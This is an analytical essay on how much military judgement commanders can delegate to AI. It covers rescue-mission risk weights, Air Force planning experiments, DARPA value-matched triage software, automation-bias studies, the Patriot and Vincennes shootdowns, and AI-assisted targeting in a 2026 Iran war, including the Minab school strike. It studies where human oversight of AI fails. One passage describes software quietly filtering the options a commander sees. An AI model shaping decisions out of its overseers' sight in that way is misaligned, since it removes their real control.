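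The rescue of the F-15E's weapon systems officer in April is a more useful test. President Trump said 100people could have died. If all lives count equally, a mission certain to save one man is worth that risk only if the chance of losing 100 people is below 1%. The real chance was surely higher, given that some of the troops became stuck in Iran. A program that counted expected deaths would probably have advised against going.

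Anyone who thinks the order was right must therefore be counting something besides the lives directly at stake, such as the promise to aircrews, the secrets the officer knew or the use Iran could make of a prisoner. That does not show that such a program would have been wrong, and it could include all of these considerations if someone gave them weights. In this case at least, what Salinas and Gioe call audacity is largely a choice of which weights to use.

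Salinas and Gioe argue more convincingly that officers would learn over the years to be cautious because of how failures are investigated, even if the software had no bias toward caution. If a commander overrules a recommendation and the helicopter goes down, investigators will find the recommendation in the records. A commander who follows it and leaves two people to drown has a much easier time at the inquiry. Salinas and Gioe want armed forces to teach officers how to disagree with the machine, and to reward well-informed risks even when they fail.

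### The Air Force's planning experiments

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that AI "might provide some help" with planning operations, which involves both prediction and judgement. The US Air Force has since tested how much AI helps through its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

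The DASH 2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a given target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews work without help, then built tools for them. Final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as the crews. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

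Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the ten were not viable. One kind of error was picking a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The Department of War says that in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This was a failure of prediction that engineers could fix, and we can learn little about judgement from it.

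DASH 3, in September, set a harder task. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain, and software from seven teams, had to produce whole courses of action, or sequences of steps to achieve the commander's intent. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software took less than a minute and the crews about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the crews' plans.

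Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for typical human performance.

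Even after allowing generously for all this, the gap is large, and real battles are stressful and unfamiliar too. It gives little support to the argument that humans should command because officers make better plans.

But the experiment did not test whether software can choose among good plans. In the launch example, sending the helicopter and sending the boat are both viable. An evaluator could pass both, and a tool that proposed both would then score 100% without helping the commander choose between them. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff develop a plan.

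The results partly support Goldfarb and Lindsay, since people have more to choose from when plans are easy to generate. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. That list has to be shortened, because a commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes, and by then the swimmers might have drifted out of the search area.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool into one workflow that identified what sensors had detected, matched forces to it and produced courses of action. An air battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said that air battle managers, like any good staff officer, package the options for a general, and that he wants computers to do that work and give the "right commander" a "menu of decisions".

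Whoever chooses which options a commander sees makes part of the decision, as does whoever sets the penalty on a helicopter's bids. Suppose the software removes every option with more than a 3.8% chance of losing a helicopter. A commander who would have accepted a 7.7% chance to keep a promise sees only boats on the list, and may not realise that the software removed a helicopter option. One remedy is for the software to show the best rejected option and the rule that excluded it.

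The latest sprint came closer to testing judgement. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenario's designers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. In the same article, Ohlund says the experiments are moving on to ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "make decisions when there is no perfect answer". The Air Force has not published figures on how well people or software handle such problems.

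### Professional forecasters and the gut feeling

In ordinary speech, "judgement" also covers an experienced officer's sense of the odds. A rescue pilot may look at a coastline and feel that the 5% probability on the screen should be 15%. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call this a prediction, and experts have lost much of their advantage at prediction.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots on the same questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, when a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to people and machines.

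Forecasters answering these questions usually have public information and time to think. But a commander's estimate of the risk to a helicopter in the next hour depends on secret reports and a handful of comparable flights, and the enemy may move a launcher after seeing the drone overhead. A pilot who has flown that coast may know something that is in no database. The best use of that knowledge is to tell the staff, so that they can add it to the forecast. If the pilot cannot give a reason for the 15%, a commander has less cause than before to prefer it to the software's 5%.

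### Setting the weights in advance

The strongest reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that people must supply the values but don't have to do so separately for each mission. A commander could decide in peacetime that a recovery is worth two crew lives. On every mission, software would then recommend the helicopter if the risk was below 7.7% and the boat if it was above, and nobody would have to repeat the moral reasoning during the mission.

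The software might also apply the commander's values more faithfully than the commander would. Suppose an officer handles two rescues, both with a 10% risk to the helicopter. The first pair of survivors are strangers, and the officer sends the boat. The second pair are old friends, and the officer sends the helicopter, which makes sense only if a recovery is worth at least 2.6 crew lives. If asked beforehand, the officer would have said that friendship should make no difference. A fixed rule would have sent the boat again, so the helicopter crew would not have been put at risk for a reason the officer rejects.

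Writing the rule down also lets the commander test it. Most people don't know how many crew lives they think a recovery is worth until they see the choices a given number leads to. Planners could show the commander twenty imagined missions and the choice the rule leads to in each. If three of the choices seem plainly wrong, the commander can change the rule before a real rescue.

But consistency helps only if the weights are right. A tired officer who misjudges one rescue may do better on the next, whereas a bad weight keeps causing the same mistake until somebody notices. The enemy can also learn a fixed threshold. And a commander can set weights only for considerations someone has thought of. For example, the rule about two crew lives does not cover a rescue that would cross into a neutral country's waters on the night before it signs a ceasefire.

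### In the Moment

In the Moment, a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tried to build software that weighs choices as people do. It began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2023) wanted algorithms that could express the attributes of trusted people, including the values they use to set priorities. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the aim as algorithmic decision-makers aligned with such people.

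The researchers use dilemmas that have no agreed right answer. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), they wrote triage scenarios in which each choice reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more severely. The unadjusted software chooses to treat the thief first, but when set to give high priority to moral desert, it chooses the other patient.

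In one version, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target. In an invented example, treating the thief first rates 0.1 for attention to merit, and treating the other patient first rates 0.9. If a medic's own decisions average 0.8, the second option is selected because it is 0.1 away, while the first is 0.7 away. If they average 0.3, the first is selected because it is 0.2 away, while the second is 0.6 away. The arithmetic is repeatable, but it depends on the model's ratings being sound.

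McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report a test with American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The team recruited 75 people and reports results for 64. It first measured four tendencies: favouring patients who were not to blame for what happened, favouring their own unit, protecting themselves, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. The participants then saw decisions by software set to match their tendencies, software set to differ from them, and software set to do neither. They rated their trust in each decision-maker and chose which they would delegate to.

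When participants had to choose between the matched software and the unadjusted kind, they chose the matched software 85% of the time. That equals the programme's target, which Kitware gives as an increase from 60% to 85%. Matching had a much weaker link to trust, with a correlation of about 0.22, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants were choosing between two machines, so the 85% doesn't measure how many medics would have preferred to make the decision themselves.

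The result is still a problem for the economic argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat prediction and judgement as separate parts of a decision, but software given a medic's past choices can predict that medic's judgement. The values still come from the medic, but the medic doesn't have to be there to apply them. McVay and colleagues also found that their measurements of people's tendencies predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated patients, so the measurements capture more than how people answer questionnaires.

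The experiment measures agreement between the software and its user, but the user may be wrong, so it doesn't show that anyone should copy the user's values. A medic who favours wounded soldiers from the same unit will presumably trust software that does so too, but the wounded from other units have no say in the choice. If two medics at one aid station have different values, somebody has to decide whose values the software will use. In the launch example, software matched to the officer who favoured old friends would have reproduced the bias that a fixed rule was supposed to remove.

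British researchers ran related trials in October 2025, testing whether medics would favour their own side, a victim over an attacker, or the patient with the better prospects. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, explains that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was AI. This reduces the risk that they were reacting to the idea of a machine instead of to its decisions. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results. The American programme began a second phase in April 2025, extending the work to cybersecurity. Kitware describes this phase's aim as delegation with no human in the loop.

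### Which parts of judgement can commanders delegate?

"Judgement" now looks like several abilities, some of which commanders can delegate to software more safely than others. Estimating the odds is prediction, and commanders should mostly leave it to software where the data are good. Planning is becoming something they can delegate too. The DASH tests were too artificial to show that software plans better than an experienced rescue staff on familiar ground, but the results make it hard to argue that software can't plan.

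Commanders can also delegate routine cases to software that applies weights they have already settled. If a boat and a helicopter are both available and the case resembles those the commander had in mind when setting the weights, a fixed rule will probably choose between the two at least as well as a tired officer would. Forces have not generally let software decide crewed launches this way, but nothing in the task itself prevents it.

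It is harder to notice that a case falls outside the rule, as with the ceasefire. A current language model with access to the news and the commander's orders could well point out the ceasefire before a busy staff officer did. Goldfarb and Lindsay thought that only people could notice such exceptions, because machines do not understand why their predictions matter. That view was reasonable in 2020. Nobody has published a test of how often a current model would miss a comparable exception in a rescue, or how often it would raise false alarms, so commanders have good reason to keep a person looking for exceptions as well. They have not yet delegated this part of judgement, though better evidence could change that.

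Better prediction does not help in choosing the weights, because no record of past rescues can show that a recovery is worth two crew lives rather than three. Software can generate a number, along with arguments for it as good as most officers'. At best, it could estimate what most aircrews would accept, and someone would still have to decide whether their opinion should settle the question.

Whoever sets the number also commits other people to act on it. A helicopter crew who fly into danger under the two-lives rule are entitled to ask who decided on it and whether that person could have decided otherwise. This reason concerns authority rather than ability, so it would apply equally to a brilliant civilian adviser whom nobody had appointed. It does not settle who should answer for the weights when the mission goes wrong.

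It also doesn't require the commander to approve every launch. A commander who sets the weights, knows what they imply and can change them has exercised judgement over a hundred rescues at once. But weights set in March will reflect what the commander knew and wanted then. If the enemy begins torturing prisoners in May, the software will keep recommending the boat at a 5% risk until someone with the authority changes the weight given to capture.

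## How well do people judge when they supervise machines?

Forces that let software apply a commander's rules usually keep someone watching for cases the rules do not cover. If people supervise machines badly, this safeguard may offer little protection.

An officer might supervise two search drones through the night, using software that marks possible survivors on the video and suggests where to look next. If the software has marked only driftwood for five hours, the officer can fail in several ways, which need different remedies.

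### How supervision fails

The officer may overlook a swimmer in plain view because the software has not drawn a box around them, or send a boat to a log because the software has marked it. Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission, and automation bias leads to both. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in students monitoring gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half the students had a computer aid that was usually right. These students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students using it followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

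People also pay less attention to a machine over time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. When they had only the engines to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. So people were able to pay attention to the system, but when they had other work, they shifted their attention away from it if it seemed reliable.

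A supervisor can watch the screen and still lack situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Operators build this awareness as they steer, so someone who takes over from an autopilot has to build it in a hurry. Canadian defence researchers ran a preliminary trial in a drone simulator with six crew positions, including a pilot, a sensor operator and image analysts. Several crew members often lost situation awareness, and they did not consider the rules of engagement or the laws of armed conflict when attacking targets. The researchers attributed the lost awareness to the crew's unfamiliarity with the system. The trial is therefore weak evidence about experienced crews, but many crews would be unfamiliar with new software fielded in the first week of a war.

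People judge worse when they are overloaded, and a quiet search can become busy within a minute. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and found that existing displays did not meet users' needs. They point out that vehicles will improve while their supervisors' attention and memory stay the same. Adding a program to monitor the automation can help, but it gives the supervisor one more thing to monitor. They also cite an analysis that found human causes in most American military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003, though a badly designed display can easily cause what investigators record as human error.

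People lose skills they stop using. The best recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But an image analyst who has spent a year accepting or rejecting the boxes that software draws on video may well have the same trouble when jamming cuts off the software and leaves only the raw video.

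### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Most people in the guided-planner experiment also underused the software, and did worse than the nine who cooperated with it.

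A supervisor can easily make a machine's results worse. Suppose a program classifies 100 distress calls as genuine or fake and gets 90 right. A reviewer who reverses 20 of its answers at random will correct about two mistakes and spoil about 18 good answers, leaving about 74 right. A reviewer who could spot every mistake but still reversed 20 answers would correct all ten mistakes, spoil ten good answers and finish with 90 again. A reviewer who reverses only eight answers, and is right about five of them, raises the total to 92.

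As the program improves, useful corrections become rarer. If it gets 99 of 100 answers right, the reviewer has to find the one mistake and leave nearly all the correct answers alone.

Accuracy isn't the only aim, however. If sending a helicopter to a decoy is much worse than delaying a genuine rescue by ten minutes, a reviewer might reasonably hold up several genuine calls to catch one fake. Whether to do so depends on how much weight the commander has given each error. The reviewer needs to know those weights and see how often the delays turn out to be justified.

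### Who relies too much on AI?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects these errors in national security decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Each participant answered twice, with any recommendation coming between the two answers, so the researchers could see when people changed their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and descriptions of the adviser's testing and training made it sound more or less dependable. A control group received no recommendation.

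In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore turn an officer who trusts the software too little into one who trusts it too much. Serving officers might behave differently, though, because the participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake. The researchers chose the public partly to avoid the effects of experts' earlier training.

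More training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of instruction in using AI, diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received sound advice, although they were free to ignore the model and knew enough medicine to do so. The study is probably a better guide to current military software than the old gauge experiments, because a language model gives its wrong answers in the same fluent prose as its right ones. However, the doctors had more time to decide than an air defence crew would.

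### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military disasters show why telling crews to trust their machines more, or less, would not solve the problem.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery got no reply when it queried the Tornado's identification equipment, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Patriot crew had trained on generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms. It also found that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. If the Patriot crew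 had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with up to 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. Searching for one raft among thousands of floating objects produces false alarms for the same reason.

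The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the reverse mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Navy investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

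The equipment on the Vincennes contributed to the error. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. According to one explanation, the system had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a different aircraft, which really was descending. The data were largely correct but hard to interpret in a crisis. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

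More trust in the machine might have saved the airliner, since the officers on the Vincennes already preferred their own interpretation. It would not have saved the Tornado, though more suspicion of the machine might have. Both crews needed a quick way to check the claim in front of them against independent information. A link to other radars could have given the Patriot crew that check, and a plain arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough for the Vincennes.

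### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran put a different kind of pressure on human supervision, with thousands of decisions spread over many staff. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

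*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says that American forces carried out 13,500 strikes and that the Maven software supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software suggested which building to strike, or only that it helped calculate the fuel needed.

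Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data. But he said, in remarks DefenseScoop reported, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. This distinction is useful for assigning authority, but the person with the final say over a target can still know almost nothing about it.

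Public evidence on Maven's reliability is limited. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's figure fell below 30%. An analyst who always deferred to it would have been right less often than one working alone. These figures are old, and current software is probably much better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose. Maven may not have caused the rise, since the intensity of a campaign and the rules governing its strikes can change over the same period.

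### What went wrong at Minab?

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base.

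The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for bombing an Iranian girls' school. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as military. The building had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer images, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

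AI's part is harder to establish. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They added that people would have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked.

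By September, the leaks suggested a somewhat different explanation. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review in which officials cited old intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staff cuts to the list, so its headline is simpler than its own summary supports. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he was not reporting a finding.

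The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have put the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have presented the site at Minab so convincingly that nobody checked the label, which would be automation bias. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Automation bias is still only an allegation in this case, because nobody has published evidence of what the reviewers saw or how long they looked. They might have trusted the same database just as readily on paper.

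The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and that human commanders decide on strikes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg, adds that Maven cannot correct errors in the military's official databases. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but the Pentagon had not published it by late October.

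The US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September. The witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a Pentagon official. They warned that human approval might not amount to control when software leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning fits the experiments well, but only the Pentagon has the records that could show how often its reviewers rejected a target and how often those rejections were correct.

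### How much time does a real check take?

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. Over the first month, at 13,000 targets, the average was one every little over three minutes. These intervals don't measure how long someone had to consider each target, because many people review targets in parallel and much of the work on fixed targets takes place before a war begins.

A better calculation of the staff needed starts with the work each check involves. If two people each spent half an hour on every target, they could compare recent satellite images with older ones, search for the place online, and find out when anyone last confirmed its military use. Checking 1,000 targets this way would take 1,000 hours. Fifty reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in the last two days before a strike. Checking 13,000 targets over a month would take about 43 reviewers working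 the same hours every day. The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands.

The number of strikes doesn't by itself explain why nobody found the school. Half an hour would probably have been more than enough to check that building. A force that can carry out thousands of strikes can also provide the reviewers, provided that its leaders assign them and let them delay strikes. This does not apply to a missile launcher that appears on a road, because it may be gone in ten minutes and a two-day review would take too long.

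A single commander could not personally check 1,000 targets in a day, because even 20 hours of work would allow only 72 seconds for each. If staff referred only the 50 with signs of civilians nearby, the commander could spend ten minutes on each in a little over eight hours. In approving the rest, the commander would in effect be judging the staff's method. This is a reasonable way to command, but only if the commander knows how the staff sort targets, because a school that the database labels as a barracks may never reach the list of 50.

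Extra time is useful only if the reviewer consults another source. At Minab, a reviewer could have spent an hour rereading the database entry and become more confident in the error. A very short review leaves no time to look for other evidence. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers using a program called Lavender had spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the report and described its systems as tools for analysts. According to Just Security, operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

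Commanders could measure how much time their reviewers need by planting known errors in the target list. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors with ten minutes per target but only 6 with one minute, one minute is too short. Reviewers who miss 14% of errors still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20, so a commander would want to repeat the test even after a perfect score. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because obvious errors would test very little.

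### Which remedies have worked?

People can supervise a machine better when it shows how uncertain it is. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. This second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that proved wrong. A rescue display could likewise show how confident the system is that it has found a survivor.

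But the software's confidence is useful only if it reflects the real source of doubt. At Minab, a program that treated the database label as certain would have shown high confidence, and the label's age would have been a better warning.

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes experiments in which people supervised a convoy of crewed and unmanned vehicles while software suggested route changes. A short written reason for each suggestion reduced misuse of the software, but more information than they needed made their performance worse. For a commander with a minute to decide, the one fact that would change the recommendation is probably more useful than a full account of how the software reached it.

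Training works best when it includes failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with automated help. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice significantly more, though the researchers warned that this might not eliminate the risk of misuse. Theo Lipsky's proposal to give officers deliberately faulty models in exercises uses the same idea. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues taught people about automation bias directly. Those people followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they did not miss fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce.

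In the same experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Adding a second signature to a target list may therefore achieve little if both people look at the same screen. It would make more sense for the second person to work from different evidence and decide before seeing the first person's answer.

Reducing the workload had a large effect in the engine-monitoring experiment, where people caught failures efficiently once they had nothing else to do. A rescue team could give one person the sole task of checking the software for a short shift. The officer with the two drones could then look after the mission while someone fresh watched the video. Short shifts matter because a dull task tires people even when it is their only one.

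Reminders about the rules are easy to give, but there is little evidence that they work. After their drone trial, the Canadian researchers designed a display that showed completed steps in green and outstanding ones in orange. The crew had to submit a checklist before requesting permission to use force, and again before requesting permission to release the weapon. The design addresses the failure the researchers saw, but they did not report a trial showing that crews then followed the rules more often. Breaking Defense reports that Cooper's memo of 26 May told Central Command's forces to protect civilians in "every target nomination" and every strike, but there is no measure of the memo's effect.

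More software may also help. Since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can reassess intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Unlike a human reviewer, an automated check does not lose concentration through boredom or fatigue. If it flagged 5% of 13,000 targets, people would have 650 to review. At half an hour each, that would take about 11 hours a day for a month.

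Reviewers may then stop looking at the other 12,350. To find out how much they would miss, the military could run the new checks on its prewar target list and have analysts examine a random sample of the unflagged targets to see how many were no longer military.

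## When must a commander delegate because there is no time or no link?

The second objection to relying on human approval is that in some missions it comes too late to be of any use. A warship's crew cannot spend half an hour checking an incoming missile, as an analyst can with a building that will still be there afterwards. A commander can also have plenty of time but be unable to reach the vehicle, because it is out of radio range or because an enemy is jamming its link by drowning out the signal with noise.

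### How much does a 30-second decision cost?

A missile 15 km from a ship and flying towards it at 900 metres per second arrives in 15,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 17 seconds, so a decision that takes 30 seconds comes 13 seconds after the impact. A rescue boat takes about 34 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles at 35 knots, and the same decision adds about 1.5% to that time. During those 30 seconds, a one-knot current moves the swimmers awaiting rescue about 15 metres.

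| Event | Time available | 30 seconds as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile 15 km away at 900 m/s | 17 seconds | 180% |
| Slow attack drone 15 km away at 50 m/s | 5 minutes | 10% |
| Rescue boat covering 20 nautical miles at 35 knots | 34 minutes | 1.5% |
| Patrol aircraft following a ship for a day | 24 hours | 0.03% |

A better radar would not help the ship much. If its antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 km away. That leaves 31 seconds. A sailor could press a button within five seconds, but could hardly check anything first.

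The table assumes that the person deciding is at the screen and decides only once. If the operator needs 20 minutes to find a colonel, the boat takes nearly 60% longer to arrive. If 30 slow drones approach together, one person who spends 30 seconds on each needs 15 minutes, but only five are available.

An operator with permission to launch the boat can send it at once and ask for the colonel's approval while it is on its way, since the colonel can still recall it. The delay then matters only if the boat reaches the danger area before the colonel answers. The objection that approval takes too long is therefore strongest for actions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as setting off an explosive. Launching an unmanned rescue boat is usually urgent but reversible.

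### What a vehicle can do when the link fails

A vehicle that loses its link can do one of four things.

- Hold. It circles or drifts until the link comes back.
- Return. It goes home, or to the last place where it had a signal.
- Continue. It carries on with the task it already has.
- Choose anew. Its software selects a different task, destination or target.

A boat might lose its link ten nautical miles from two swimmers. If it holds its position, it may have fuel for weeks, but the swimmers can't survive that long. If it returns, the force keeps the boat, but the swimmers must wait for another one. If it continues, it reaches their last reported position in 17 minutes. If it can choose a new destination, it might follow their drift and find them, or it might head for a decoy.

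A vehicle can also combine these behaviours. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett describes reconnaissance drones that lose contact with their operators. Each drone visits the areas where planners expect enemy equipment, compares what its camera detects with a ranked list, and estimates the coordinates of any match. It then flies back toward where the jamming began until it can transmit its findings and receive new orders. Corbett thought that the necessary techniques existed in 2025 but that no single military system had all of them.

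The same plan would suit a search. A drone that finds a raft but can't report it from there is of little use to the people aboard, so it makes sense for the drone to go back and report. Nobody would be watching the raft in the meantime, although with two drones, one could stay.

An enemy who learns how the boats respond to a lost link can exploit it. If they always return when jammed, one jammer near the swimmers is enough to stop the rescue. If they always continue to the last beacon, the enemy can plant a false one and then jam the link to the operator who might have noticed something wrong with it. Planners should therefore plan for the enemy cutting the link deliberately.

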